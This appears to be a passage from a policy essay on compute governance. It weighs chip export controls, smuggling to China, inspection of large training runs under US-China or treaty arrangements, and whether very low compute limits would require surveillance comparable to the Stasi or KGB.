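Export licensing has an effect despite extensive smuggling. If smuggling supplied a third of China's compute, the rest came from legal imports and Chinese factories, and without the controls Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more American chips. Licensing burdens mainly traders and foreign companies, and it gives officials no reason to look into anyone's private life. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could check what exported chips were doing, governments could allow some sales that they now ban.

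The Megaspeed case shows how much a simple count of chips can reveal about company reports. A cap on "capabilities" research would be harder to audit, since staff could describe the same work in different ways. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. This would sharply cut false alarms by leaving far fewer jobs to check. Auditors would still have to add up the compute used by small jobs that belong to the same project.

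One country can begin such reports without waiting for others. Lifland and colleagues think domestic rules may be a good place to start, partly because less capable American models would slow Chinese developers too. Two years of American audits would also give other governments results to judge, including the mistakes.

An agreement on thousands of chips would cover few enough sites for inspectors to visit them all. A company that cheated would risk its chip supply, and its staff could resign and reveal the cheating. Monitoring would be much weaker against a great power. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers of monitoring until researchers make substantial progress on them, and the layers that rely on staff are least useful where a secret police force watches the staff. They add that a technical rule can be fully verifiable and still fail to prevent the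 harm it was written for.

Daley considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but would not cap the size of runs. A government would gain less by cheating than it would under a cap, because it could train the same model openly. Cheating would still give it the advantage of surprise, so Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did expect this would have little reason to sign. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are hopeful that verification could give the two countries more scope to cooperate on shared risks, though they also examine its limits.

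MIRI's draft treaty would have the same strengths as the agreement on thousands of chips, since most computing power is in large sites whatever the threshold. But the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have moved to China would fill more than 41,000 clusters of 16, which inspectors could not find by their power use. Inspectors would also have no physical object to check when enforcing the treaty's restrictions on research.

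### Does a strict limit need a surveillance state?

Critics say it does. Their argument has four premises:

1. To prevent a catastrophe, a limit must stop nearly every serious violation.
2. As algorithms improve, a serious violation will need less and less compute, until ordinary hardware is enough.
3. Authorities can find forbidden work on ordinary hardware only by watching the people who might do it.
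4. Watching so many people, permanently and in secret, is what a surveillance state does.

Supporters of compute limits usually reply that only very low thresholds and bans on research fit this description. They are right today about a limit set at thousands of chips, which requires officials to watch factories and large buildings. Officials can learn that a site draws 100 megawatts without reading an engineer's letters.

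Whether the first premise holds depends on the purpose of the limit. It holds for a ban on superhuman AI, if the ban's supporters are right about the danger. It does not hold for export controls, or for a cap meant to gain a year for making AI safer.

The second premise is the strongest, and it is also a problem for the reply. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today and that better algorithms keep cutting the requirement to a third every year, the historical estimate behind MIRI's low threshold. The same run would need about 1,100 chips in two years, 120 in four, and 16 in just under six. A government that kept lowering its threshold to match would move from watching data centres to watching laboratories, and eventually homes. So a high threshold avoids the surveillance state only for a time, and nobody knows how long. The trend could slow once developers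 run out of easy improvements, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

The third premise is too strong. Factory records could still show who had bought AI chips, even in small numbers, and East Germany's permit rule shows how much easier enforcement gets when possession alone is the offence. But records would not help with home computers or ideas.

How far the fourth premise holds depends on who counts as a possible violator. Scher's best guess was that tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier of AI. At the Stasi's ratio of one employee to 180 residents, watching 50,000 of them would take about 280 employees. Watching 20 million software engineers would take about 111,000, more than the Stasi ever had. Watching even 50,000 people would affect many others. The KGB, for example, recruited the fathers of a few Lithuanian teenagers to find out what the teenagers were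 planning.

The critics also assume that a surveillance state would succeed, which the archives do little to support. When one Lithuanian priest in nine was an informer, 17,000 people still signed a petition that reached the West, and the *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania* was published for 17 years. These offences needed only paper and trust, as would a forbidden discussion between two researchers. A surveillance state would also be well placed to hide an AI project of its own. Someone who accepts all four premises therefore has more reason to doubt that any government could enforce a very low limit than to expect that a secret police force could.
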